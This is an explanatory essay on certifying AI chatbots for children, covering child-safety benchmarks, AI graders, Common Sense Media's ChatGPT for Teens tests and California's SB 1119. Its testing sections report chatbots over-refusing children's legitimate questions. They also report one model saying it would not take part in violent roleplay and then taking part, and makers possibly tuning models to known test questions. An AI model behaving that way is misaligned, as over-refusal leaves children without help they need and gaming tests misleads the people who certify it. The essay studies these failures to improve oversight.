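The test questions also need to include messages from children who don't say plainly what is wrong. Common Sense Media (2025) found that four leading chatbots had got better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. A test that used only explicit statements would have missed much of that problem.

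### Holding whole conversations

Chatbots can do well on single questions and still fail in a long conversation, as PIRG found with AI toys. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that testers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude found in November 2025 that performance also "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

Testing a chatbot through long conversations takes people a lot of time, so some researchers have a second AI play the child. For KIDBench, Arif and colleagues gave the simulated child a situation and a goal, such as asking innocent follow-up questions that gradually push the chatbot towards an explanation unsuitable for the child's age. They used 100 of these scenarios, and the quality of replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on the five-point scale.

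In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) simulated children in four age groups, from 6–8 to 15–17. They gave the youngest group a smaller vocabulary, shorter messages and more random word choice. The simulated children held five-turn conversations with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. All four companies have since released newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average safety score was 0.715 for ages 6–8 and 0.797 for ages 9–11, the highest of the four groups. The paper reports the youngest group's score as 11.5% lower, but the difference is 10.3% when measured from the higher score.

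Some of that drop may come from how the replies were marked. Murali and colleagues used a different list of forbidden phrases for each age group and gave zero to any reply containing one. The phrase "meet up" counted as high-risk for a 7-year-old but not for a 16-year-old. Stricter marking for younger children makes sense, but it means the drop reflects both the standard and the quality of the replies.

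It is also unclear how well an AI can stand in for a child. The simulated children matched recordings of real children's speech on measures such as sentence length, but Murali and colleagues don't claim that the simulations behave like real children. A real 7-year-old may misunderstand a reply, change the subject or stop answering. A certifier could use simulated children to search widely for problems and have trained people repeat a sample of the conversations.

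Common Sense Media has its staff pose as teenagers, using ordinary accounts registered to a teenager's age. Torney, who leads the organisation's AI assessments, explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that most researchers instead test the underlying model directly because it is cheaper. That can leave out the hidden instructions, filters, memory and parental controls that a child would encounter. Torney adds that a researcher with a test account still isn't a teenager. For a certificate, testing the real product seems essential, even if it means running fewer conversations.

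### Grading the replies

If a certifier held 3,000 conversations of 20 replies each, a person would need 1,000 hours to grade the 60,000 replies at a minute each. The three benchmarks therefore use AI graders, which are language models that score each reply against written criteria.

The choice of grader affects the score. Arif and colleagues compared seven models as graders on 100 replies and chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro partly because it was consistent and cheap. It also gave lower scores on average than the other six. They acknowledge that a strict grader is not necessarily accurate, though grading too harshly is safer than missing a dangerous reply.

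A grader may also give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. Murali and colleagues used only OpenAI's GPT-4o as a grader, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5, ranked first. This doesn't prove bias, but a certifier could easily avoid the suspicion by using graders from several companies. CAREBench uses three, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although the OpenAI grader, GPT-5.4, also wrote some of the replies being graded.

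People sometimes disagree on the right grade too. When a second parent regraded some of CAREBench's replies as acceptable or unacceptable, the two parents agreed on 78% of them. They would have agreed on about 54% by chance, given how often each used the two grades. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI grader that agreed with a parent 78% of the time would do about as well as another parent. But whether a chatbot close to the pass mark passed could depend on which parents graded it.

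Even a fairly accurate grader can give a misleading total when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. It fails 90 bad replies and 495 good ones, so a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% appears to fail nearly 6% of the time. People should therefore check the replies the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes.

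### When a refusal is the wrong answer

Many tests count a refusal as a safe reply. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people whether they agreed. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from a child in difficulty, with two real chatbot replies to each, and judged whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off.

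The practitioners valued replies that explained the risks, asked about the child's situation and directed the child to someone trustworthy. They thought a chatbot should help children reach human help rather than replace it. They also identified replies that looked appropriate but could do harm. For example, a child who finally admits to being hurt at home may take a polite refusal as a sign that nobody wants to hear about it. Cha and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such barriers can delay young people from seeking help again.

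This was a small study of single replies, and the practitioners were predicting how a child would react. Still, their judgement is a better guide than the assumption that refusing is always safe. In KIDBench, when nothing in the question suggested that a child was asking, a quarter of the replies refused without offering guidance, and for self-harm questions the share was 84%. A test that checked only for dangerous instructions would have passed those replies.

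Telling a child to talk to a parent is not always safe either. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult who was not involved.

Over-refusal needs its own test. CAREBench deliberately leaves it out, on the grounds that developers measure it elsewhere. Another benchmark treats a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party as unsuitable for a classroom chatbot. Cha and colleagues point out that this is a reasonable question for a young person to ask, and the answer might keep a teenager safe.

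A certifier could pair each risky question with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, it could pair a question about how to hide a strict diet with one about what makes a good packed lunch. The chatbot would have to handle the first safely and answer the second helpfully. Without the second requirement, its maker could raise its safety score by training it to refuse all questions about food.

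### How many tests are enough

Suppose Acorn gets through *n* separate tests for one kind of harm without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives about 3/*n* as the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the result. So 200 tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the certifier would need about 3,000 tests without a failure for each kind of harm, or about 4,700 if it allowed one failure.

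These tests must also differ from one another. If the certifier reworded one question 3,000 times, Acorn might pass every time for the same reason, and the certifier would learn little about how it answers other questions.

A pass mark of 95% is easier to test but still leaves a lot of doubt. A score of 190 out of 200 is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 91% to 97%. A chatbot with a true rate of 93% would score at least 190 about one time in six. If its maker could run the test three times and submit the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 42%. A certifier should therefore count every attempt. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is above 95%, it should require at least 196 out of 200.

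Common Sense Media applies its 95% threshold to detecting clear crisis disclosures. It says it does not expect perfection because people make mistakes too. Missing 5% of crisis messages in a test does not mean that 5% of all children's conversations go wrong, since most children are asking about homework or games. The number of children harmed also depends on how many use the chatbot and how often they are in crisis.

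Long conversations are harder to assess statistically because each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the turns are not independent. If they were independent and a chatbot had a 1% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail at least once in about 40% of 50-turn conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If it instead failed in a fifth of the turns in 5% of conversations and never in the rest, its average failure rate per turn would still be 1%, but only about 5% of conversations would contain a failure.

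If a chatbot gets less reliable as a conversation goes on, a 1% failure rate measured on opening questions will underestimate the danger in a long chat. Testers can correct for this by counting failed conversations as well as failed replies, and by reporting the results by conversation length.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the fullest public test of a chatbot for a particular age band. Its testers ran about 4,000 prompts, roughly half in the five weeks before the August launch and the rest in the five weeks from 25 August. They used accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds and some registered to adults.

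The mental health tests used 390 different prompts. Before testing, three psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource: a hotline, a particular kind of medical or mental health professional, or a more general medical service. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of resource.

| Help in the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
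| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals after the launch, and it fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, delusional beliefs and disordered eating. With 201 prompts, the drop from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is less likely to be chance, and the shortfall against 95% is far too large to be.

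The result depends heavily on what counts as a referral. The tests counted a reply as a miss if it only told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. If such replies had counted as successes, the overall score after the launch would have been at least 94%. A trusted adult is often the most useful suggestion for a 9-year-old, who may not be able to call a hotline or book an appointment, but leaving out the hotline is much harder to defend when the user is a suicidal 16-year-old. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says ChatGPT refers Americans who express suicidal intent to 988, the national crisis line. In the tests, hotline referrals for suicide and self-harm fell from 88% before the launch to 77% after it.

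The changes also varied by topic. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts judged that none of the 30 warranted one. A teenager who keeps getting unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. Replies were about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, which is a poor fit for a 13-year-old. The share of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts that ended with a question, often a check on whether the teenager was safe, fell from 28% before the launch to 2% after it. The practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues wanted the opposite.

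ChatGPT refused explicit requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, and generally did not give self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. It was less reliable with violent roleplay, and sometimes said it would not take part and then did. The testers found no detectable difference between its replies to accounts registered at 13 and at 17. This suggests that it has one mode for all teenagers, so a certificate for ages 13 to 15 would mean no more than one for ages 13 to 17.

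Testers tried out parental alerts on new accounts by playing four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour, and no alerts came. An account that they used for weeks before the launch produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, a similar account produced two alerts, both within an hour. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no more came as the testers continued to write about the same problems.

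### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI said the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, according to Fried's *ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows* (2026). Its strongest objection, about the alerts, is that "the bulk" of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI checks a parent's identity before linking the parent's account to a teenager's, to avoid connecting the teenager to the wrong adult, and this can take several hours. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

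Common Sense Media learned of the delay, which OpenAI said was about three hours, only when OpenAI reviewed a draft of the report. Common Sense Media then checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but their parents had also been linked for weeks, so either could explain the difference. The accounts linked for more than three hours without an alert count against OpenAI's explanation, but how strongly depends on how many there were. A better test would link new accounts, leave them alone for two days, and then start the crisis conversations. If alerts arrived, OpenAI would be largely right. Even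 so, a parent who had just linked an account could not have known that the alerts weren't working yet. OpenAI has since added the delay to its help page.

OpenAI also disputed the hotline results, saying that its own, much larger body of data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the same period. Both claims could be true, because Common Sense Media gave the same prompts before and after the launch, whereas real teenagers choose their own subjects. If many of them ask about drugs, where referrals rose sharply, the total could go up even as referrals for depression collapsed. The total could also rise because more teenagers were using ChatGPT. To settle the question, OpenAI would need to publish the share of serious conversations on each topic that led to a referral.

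OpenAI said its age prediction system can take up to two weeks to judge a user's age, and the testers had used the adult accounts for only seven days. The objection to the test's length is reasonable, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full teen protections.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree about what ChatGPT's homework control should do, more than about the tests. Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a teenager instead of supplying answers, but the teenager can turn this off by deleting a word from the message. Common Sense Media counts that as a failure. OpenAI says it made the feature flexible on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts. A certifier would avoid such disputes by publishing in advance what each parental control had to do.

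Common Sense Media lists several weaknesses in its testing. It tested only in the San Francisco area and left out voice conversations. It did not calculate how often its human raters agreed with each other, so nobody can tell how much the scores depended on who did the marking. It also could not separate the effects of the new teen settings from any changes OpenAI made to the underlying model over the summer.

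### When to test again

AI companies often respond to a bad result by saying that the product has changed. Meta said the November 2025 tests took place before it introduced important safety updates for teenagers, according to Education Week (2025). That may well have been true. Torney says a full assessment can take weeks and that the product may have changed by the time the results come out.

The same delay could make a good result out of date. A reasonable retesting rule, modelled on the one for material changes to toys, would be:

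| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All tests |
| New hidden instructions or filters | All severe-harm and over-refusal tests, and a sample of the rest |
| Memory added or extended | Long conversations, and conversations spread over several days |
| New age checks or parental alerts | Those features, on both new and established accounts |
| Voice or images added | All tests, in the new format |

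The first two kinds of change should suspend the certificate for the new version until it passes. Meanwhile, the maker could keep the old version running for children. This rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, so that the maker could release a fix for a dangerous fault at once and have the certifier check it within a few days.

A short automatic test could run every night to catch changes that the maker did not report or did not think important. If hotline referrals for depression fell from 63% to 3%, a test of just 50 prompts would reveal the drop by the next morning. The certifier should keep some of its questions secret and replace them regularly, because a maker can train a chatbot to do well on known questions without making it much safer.

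Tests before release will always miss things that real children do, so the certifier should also look at conversations from ordinary use. A random sample alone would probably miss rare problems. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The maker could use a filter to pick out suspicious conversations for people to review, and add a random sample of the rest to see what the filter misses.

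Suppose Acorn has a million conversations in a month and the filter flags 2,000. Reviewers read all of those, plus 3,000 of the others chosen at random, and find nothing wrong in the 3,000. By the same rule as before, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged conversations are probably dangerous. That could still leave nearly 1,000 dangerous conversations, so the result would be reassuring about the filter but wouldn't show that Acorn was safe.

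Reading children's conversations is also a serious intrusion, particularly when a child has told a chatbot something they haven't told their parents. The maker should first remove names and other identifying details, and only trained reviewers should see the text. The reviewers would also need a plan for responding when they find a child in danger, because the conversation might be weeks old by then.

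## Who would certify a chatbot, and with what legal force

Someone would have to run these tests, pay for them and act on a bad result. There are three options in the United States: a rating board run by the AI industry, reviews by a non-profit, and audits required by law. California passed an audit law, Senate Bill 1119, in September 2026. It will require large companies to pay for outside audits of the companion chatbots they offer to children, but it sets no pass mark and produces no rating that a parent could look up.

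### A film board for AI

An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes an industry rating board for AI modeled on the film industry's. Such a board could start work without waiting for Congress and, as a private body, could reject a product without raising a constitutional question.

An equivalent of the cinemas that refuse unrated films is hard to find, because app stores can't keep children off a chatbot's website. The companies that supply the underlying models may be better placed to enforce ratings. OpenAI, which cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear, could make a rating a condition of using its models. If the other big suppliers did the same, a small company would find it much harder to sell an unrated chatbot. This would not cover models that anyone can download and run, and a supplier would be unlikely to cut off its own chatbot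 over a bad rating.

A few large companies would presumably pay most of the board's costs, so it would face the same pressures as Hollywood's board, which seems to have favoured some profitable films. Letting parents appeal against a lenient rating would help, and so would giving people from outside the industry a real vote, as Germany does. AI companies have little reason to accept either change unless they expect something worse from legislators.

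### Review by a non-profit

Common Sense Media has published ratings of AI products since 2023. Its approach is closer to that of PIRG's toy reports than to that of a film board. Its testers use ordinary accounts, so it doesn't need a maker's permission, and it can publish its reasons at length. But it mostly tests products that children are already using, and it can't make a company fix anything. Amazon removed AI toys after bad publicity, but ChatGPT is available on its own website, which no retailer can remove.

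Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it assesses. Common Sense Media also worked with OpenAI on a proposed California law in early 2026. Its critical report on ChatGPT for Teens later that year suggests that the partnership didn't secure a favourable review. But one critical report can't show that it always treats funders and other companies equally. It could test this by having outsiders regrade a sample of its chatbot conversations without knowing which company made each chatbot, much as researchers compared films from big studios and independents.

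Companies can also influence a review before it comes out. OpenAI's comments on the draft of the ChatGPT report made the final version more accurate. To show that a company's comments only corrected errors, a reviewer could publish them with a list of the resulting changes.

### From a veto to a law

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder one, which requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind minors that they are talking to AI. He vetoed Assembly Bill (AB) 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom warned in his veto message that this might amount to a total ban for minors, which was a reasonable concern because no chatbot's failure rate is zero.

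Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in January 2026 to propose a ballot measure, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). The measure included parental controls, enforcement by the state's Attorney General, and independent audits with reports to the state. Child-safety and civil society groups objected to both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), and the two organizations dropped the measure. Business groups also preferred the legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", in the words of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026).

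Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February, and the Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The bill borrowed from the ballot measure. It lost much of its force over the summer, as a comparison of the June draft with the final text makes clear:

| Provision | June draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | By January 2029, then every two years |
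| Rules for audits | Attorney General writes them | Recognised industry standards, where any exist |
| Full audit report | Goes to the Attorney General | Attorney General can request it "for cause" |
| Attorney General's public report | Every year | None |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes, anonymised | None |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No |

A later draft would also have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors, according to CalMatters (2026). Legislators removed that duty before the final vote. It was the bill's closest equivalent to a safety standard, because a company could have followed every procedure and still violated it.

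### What companies must do

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), treats everyone under 18 as a child. It has a few special rules for those under or over 16, but no age band such as 9 to 12. Its definition of a companion chatbot could well include a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, but perhaps not a version of Acorn that only helped with homework and had no memory.

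From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The assessment must summarise any tests for physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The company must name the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any tests of its own. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

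A company that lets children use its chatbot must also turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious, among other things. PEGI's new criteria only raise the age grade of a game that pressures children to return, whereas these California rules forbid the equivalent behaviour in chatbots.

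The first independent audit is due by January 2029. A company that launches its first companion chatbot after that date needs an audit before release. Before an update, a company must order a new audit only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

Suppose a large company launches Acorn in March 2028, has it audited that December, and replaces the underlying model in June 2029. The company must write a new risk assessment, but if that finds no added risk, no auditor has to examine the new model until December 2030. A company that thought its update was safer would probably conclude in good faith that it didn't need an audit, even if some protections had got worse, as they did with ChatGPT for Teens. The toy rule on material changes is stricter because it applies whether or not the maker expects a problem.

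### Who may audit, and by what standard

The company chooses and pays its auditor, much as a toy maker chooses its laboratory. From January 2029, a second law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a state register to audit AI systems for compliance with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't review its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its independence. Nobody may work on an audit if they had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them join as soon as the audit ends.

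Registering as an auditor is easier than getting government acceptance as a toy laboratory. An auditor describes its services and methods, pays a fee, and can lose its registration if it breaks the rules. The state doesn't check the auditor's competence first, and must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The register doesn't have to open until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first child-safety audits. SB 1119 requires an independent auditor from the start, but the detailed rules on independence apply to registered auditors. A company that completes its audit early may therefore be able to use an auditor that those rules don't yet cover.

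Neither law sets a test for chatbots. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones are available. There are research benchmarks such as KIDBench for a chatbot's conversation with a 10-year-old, but probably no established audit standard. Another new law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Those organisations could eventually develop such a standard.

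An SB 1119 audit is mainly a check on paperwork. The auditor reports whether the company has policies to comply with the law and follows them, and documents the testing behind its safety measures. Auditors have a right to the documents they need, but the law doesn't require them to talk to the chatbot. The audit resembles NICAM's supervision of Dutch film coders, except that NICAM also rates a sample of films itself.

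### Secret reports and large fines

The company must send the Attorney General a summary of the audit within 30 business days of receiving it, and post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The full report stays with the company unless the Attorney General requests it for cause. The company can then black out trade secrets, and the state must keep the report confidential but can use it in enforcement.

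The public will be able to report problems to a company from July 2027, and to the Attorney General by January 2028. The June draft would have let people read other people's reports to the company, but the final text doesn't. A parent whose child gets a dangerous reply may therefore have no way to find out whether it has happened before.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If one negligent violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, compared with the ESRB's $1 million. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the law. Families can sue over actual harm caused by failures in areas such as crisis support, default settings and harmful replies, but not over a missing or careless audit.

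The three American models divide the work differently:

| | Industry board | Common Sense Media | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release | Mostly after release | Company's assessment before release; audit usually later |
| Who pays the examiner | Makers, through fees | Donors, including some makers | The company under audit |
| Published result | A rating | A rating and report | A high-level summary |
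| Power to stop a product | App stores or model suppliers, if they agree | None | A court, at the Attorney General's request |

None of the systems for film ratings, game ratings and toy safety combines an outside test before release with a published result and the power to keep a product off the market. Toy law comes closest, although parents rarely see the laboratory's report.

### The French charter

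France briefly seemed about to move closer to real certification. According to La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l'IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said on 9 November 2026 that AI companies would accept the principle of "pre-certification", under which their models would be studied before children could use them. The companies were to include OpenAI and Anthropic. The same report described the planned commitments more modestly, as independent evaluations of AI systems on the market and access to data about the models.

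The president's office, the Élysée, published the text the next day as *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). Its headings cover common principles, independent research, the organisation of a research programme, and methods of evaluation, and none mentions certification. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) reported that the word appears nowhere in the charter, and that companies do their own testing before release, where they consider it relevant. An AI writes the whole newspaper, so its account should be treated with caution, but it is consistent with the headings and La Télé's description.

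The charter could still be useful to a certifier. OpenAI, a signatory, pledged $2 million to the charter's associated research network, partly to develop tools for measuring AI's risks to children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. California's auditors will need such tools by 2029. An international coalition that includes Save the Children has gone further and called on governments to require proof that AI systems affecting children are safe before anyone sells them.

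### Objections from both sides

Trade groups mostly object to the cost. The American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would burden start-ups disproportionately, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law largely addresses this objection by exempting companies with yearly revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. These companies must still assess risks and follow the rules on default settings.

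The exemption arguably goes too far, because an app with little revenue can have millions of young users. The same objection applies to copying the toy law's exemption for small makers. A shared laboratory that ran standard tests for a modest fee could keep costs down for small companies.

The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, warned that California's audit laws would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois already requires yearly outside audits of the developers of the most advanced AI. Newsom has asked for national rules, as has OpenAI, which supported California's audit laws. SB 1119 accepts an audit under another law if its scope is similar enough, but an audit of catastrophic risks would presumably not qualify. A practical answer would be to score one set of chatbot tests against each state's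 standards, much as IARC applies different countries' standards to one questionnaire.

A more serious objection is that strict rules could deprive children of useful tools. Under SB 1119, a company that bars minors avoids most of the law's duties if it follows the age-checking rules. Some companies will probably do that instead of building a good children's mode. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, before this law existed. Teenagers who get round such a ban end up with the adult version, which may be worse for them than an imperfect version made for teenagers.

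Chatbots that admit children may also become too cautious. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures against a chatbot "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child. Children often ask chatbots about their health, and a company might block many harmless questions to be safe. The law protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but it doesn't require companies to measure over-refusal, so auditors may never notice if a chatbot refuses to explain puberty.

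Several child-safety groups thought the bill was too weak. Children Now and Encode supported the June draft but wanted it strengthened, and the Children's Advocacy Institute made its support conditional on amendments. Legislators then cut the annual audits and the Attorney General's public reports, so these groups are probably less satisfied with the bill now.

The legislature justified the secrecy as protecting companies' proprietary information. Safety is also a reason for some of the secrecy, since a full report might include the exact messages that get past a chatbot's filters. But a company could publish its scores for each kind of harm, and the number of tests behind them, without revealing those messages. A parent would learn more from the share of crisis referrals a chatbot missed than from a summary of internal controls.

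### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. If it does, many rules about the content of replies will be as hard to defend as California's violent games law, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown*.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death produced an early ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, as the company argued it did. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

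The companies argue that a chatbot's replies are words, that its makers shape those words through training and instructions, and that people have a right to read them. *Brown* confirmed that children have such rights too. The counterargument is that nobody at the company chooses or even sees a particular reply, so a law against it doesn't suppress anyone's message. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a platform is expressing itself when it leaves content decisions to an AI.

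The reader's right to receive information seems the stronger of the companies' arguments, because it doesn't depend on identifying a speaker. A teenager who asks about contraception loses information if the state blocks the answer, whoever or whatever wrote it. The argument is much weaker as a defence of a reply that encourages a child to kill himself.

The most difficult precedent for SB 1119 is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court covering California. An earlier state law had required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material. The court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on which content harms children and act as censors for the state. SB 1119 also requires written risk assessments. California can reply that the new law concerns injuries from a company's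 own product, including physical and financial ones, and that the assessments mostly stay inside the company. Those differences are real, but they may not be enough to uphold every part of the law.

If a court struck down the risk assessment, the rest of SB 1119 could survive, but nothing would trigger audits of updates, which depend on what the assessment finds. The rules on memory, notifications and time limits look safer from legal challenge because they apply whatever the chatbot says. The ban on sexual material is also fairly safe after the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on explicit websites. Rules against flattery or claims of consciousness are more vulnerable, because a court would have to look at the content of each reply to apply them.

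A law requiring state approval before a chatbot's release would face the greatest legal difficulty. If a chatbot's replies count as speech, the law would resemble the film censorship that the Supreme Court restricted in 1965, when it required censors to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by starting with schools. A state could require an independent tester's certificate for any chatbot it buys for classrooms, and companies could still offer uncertified ones to everyone else.
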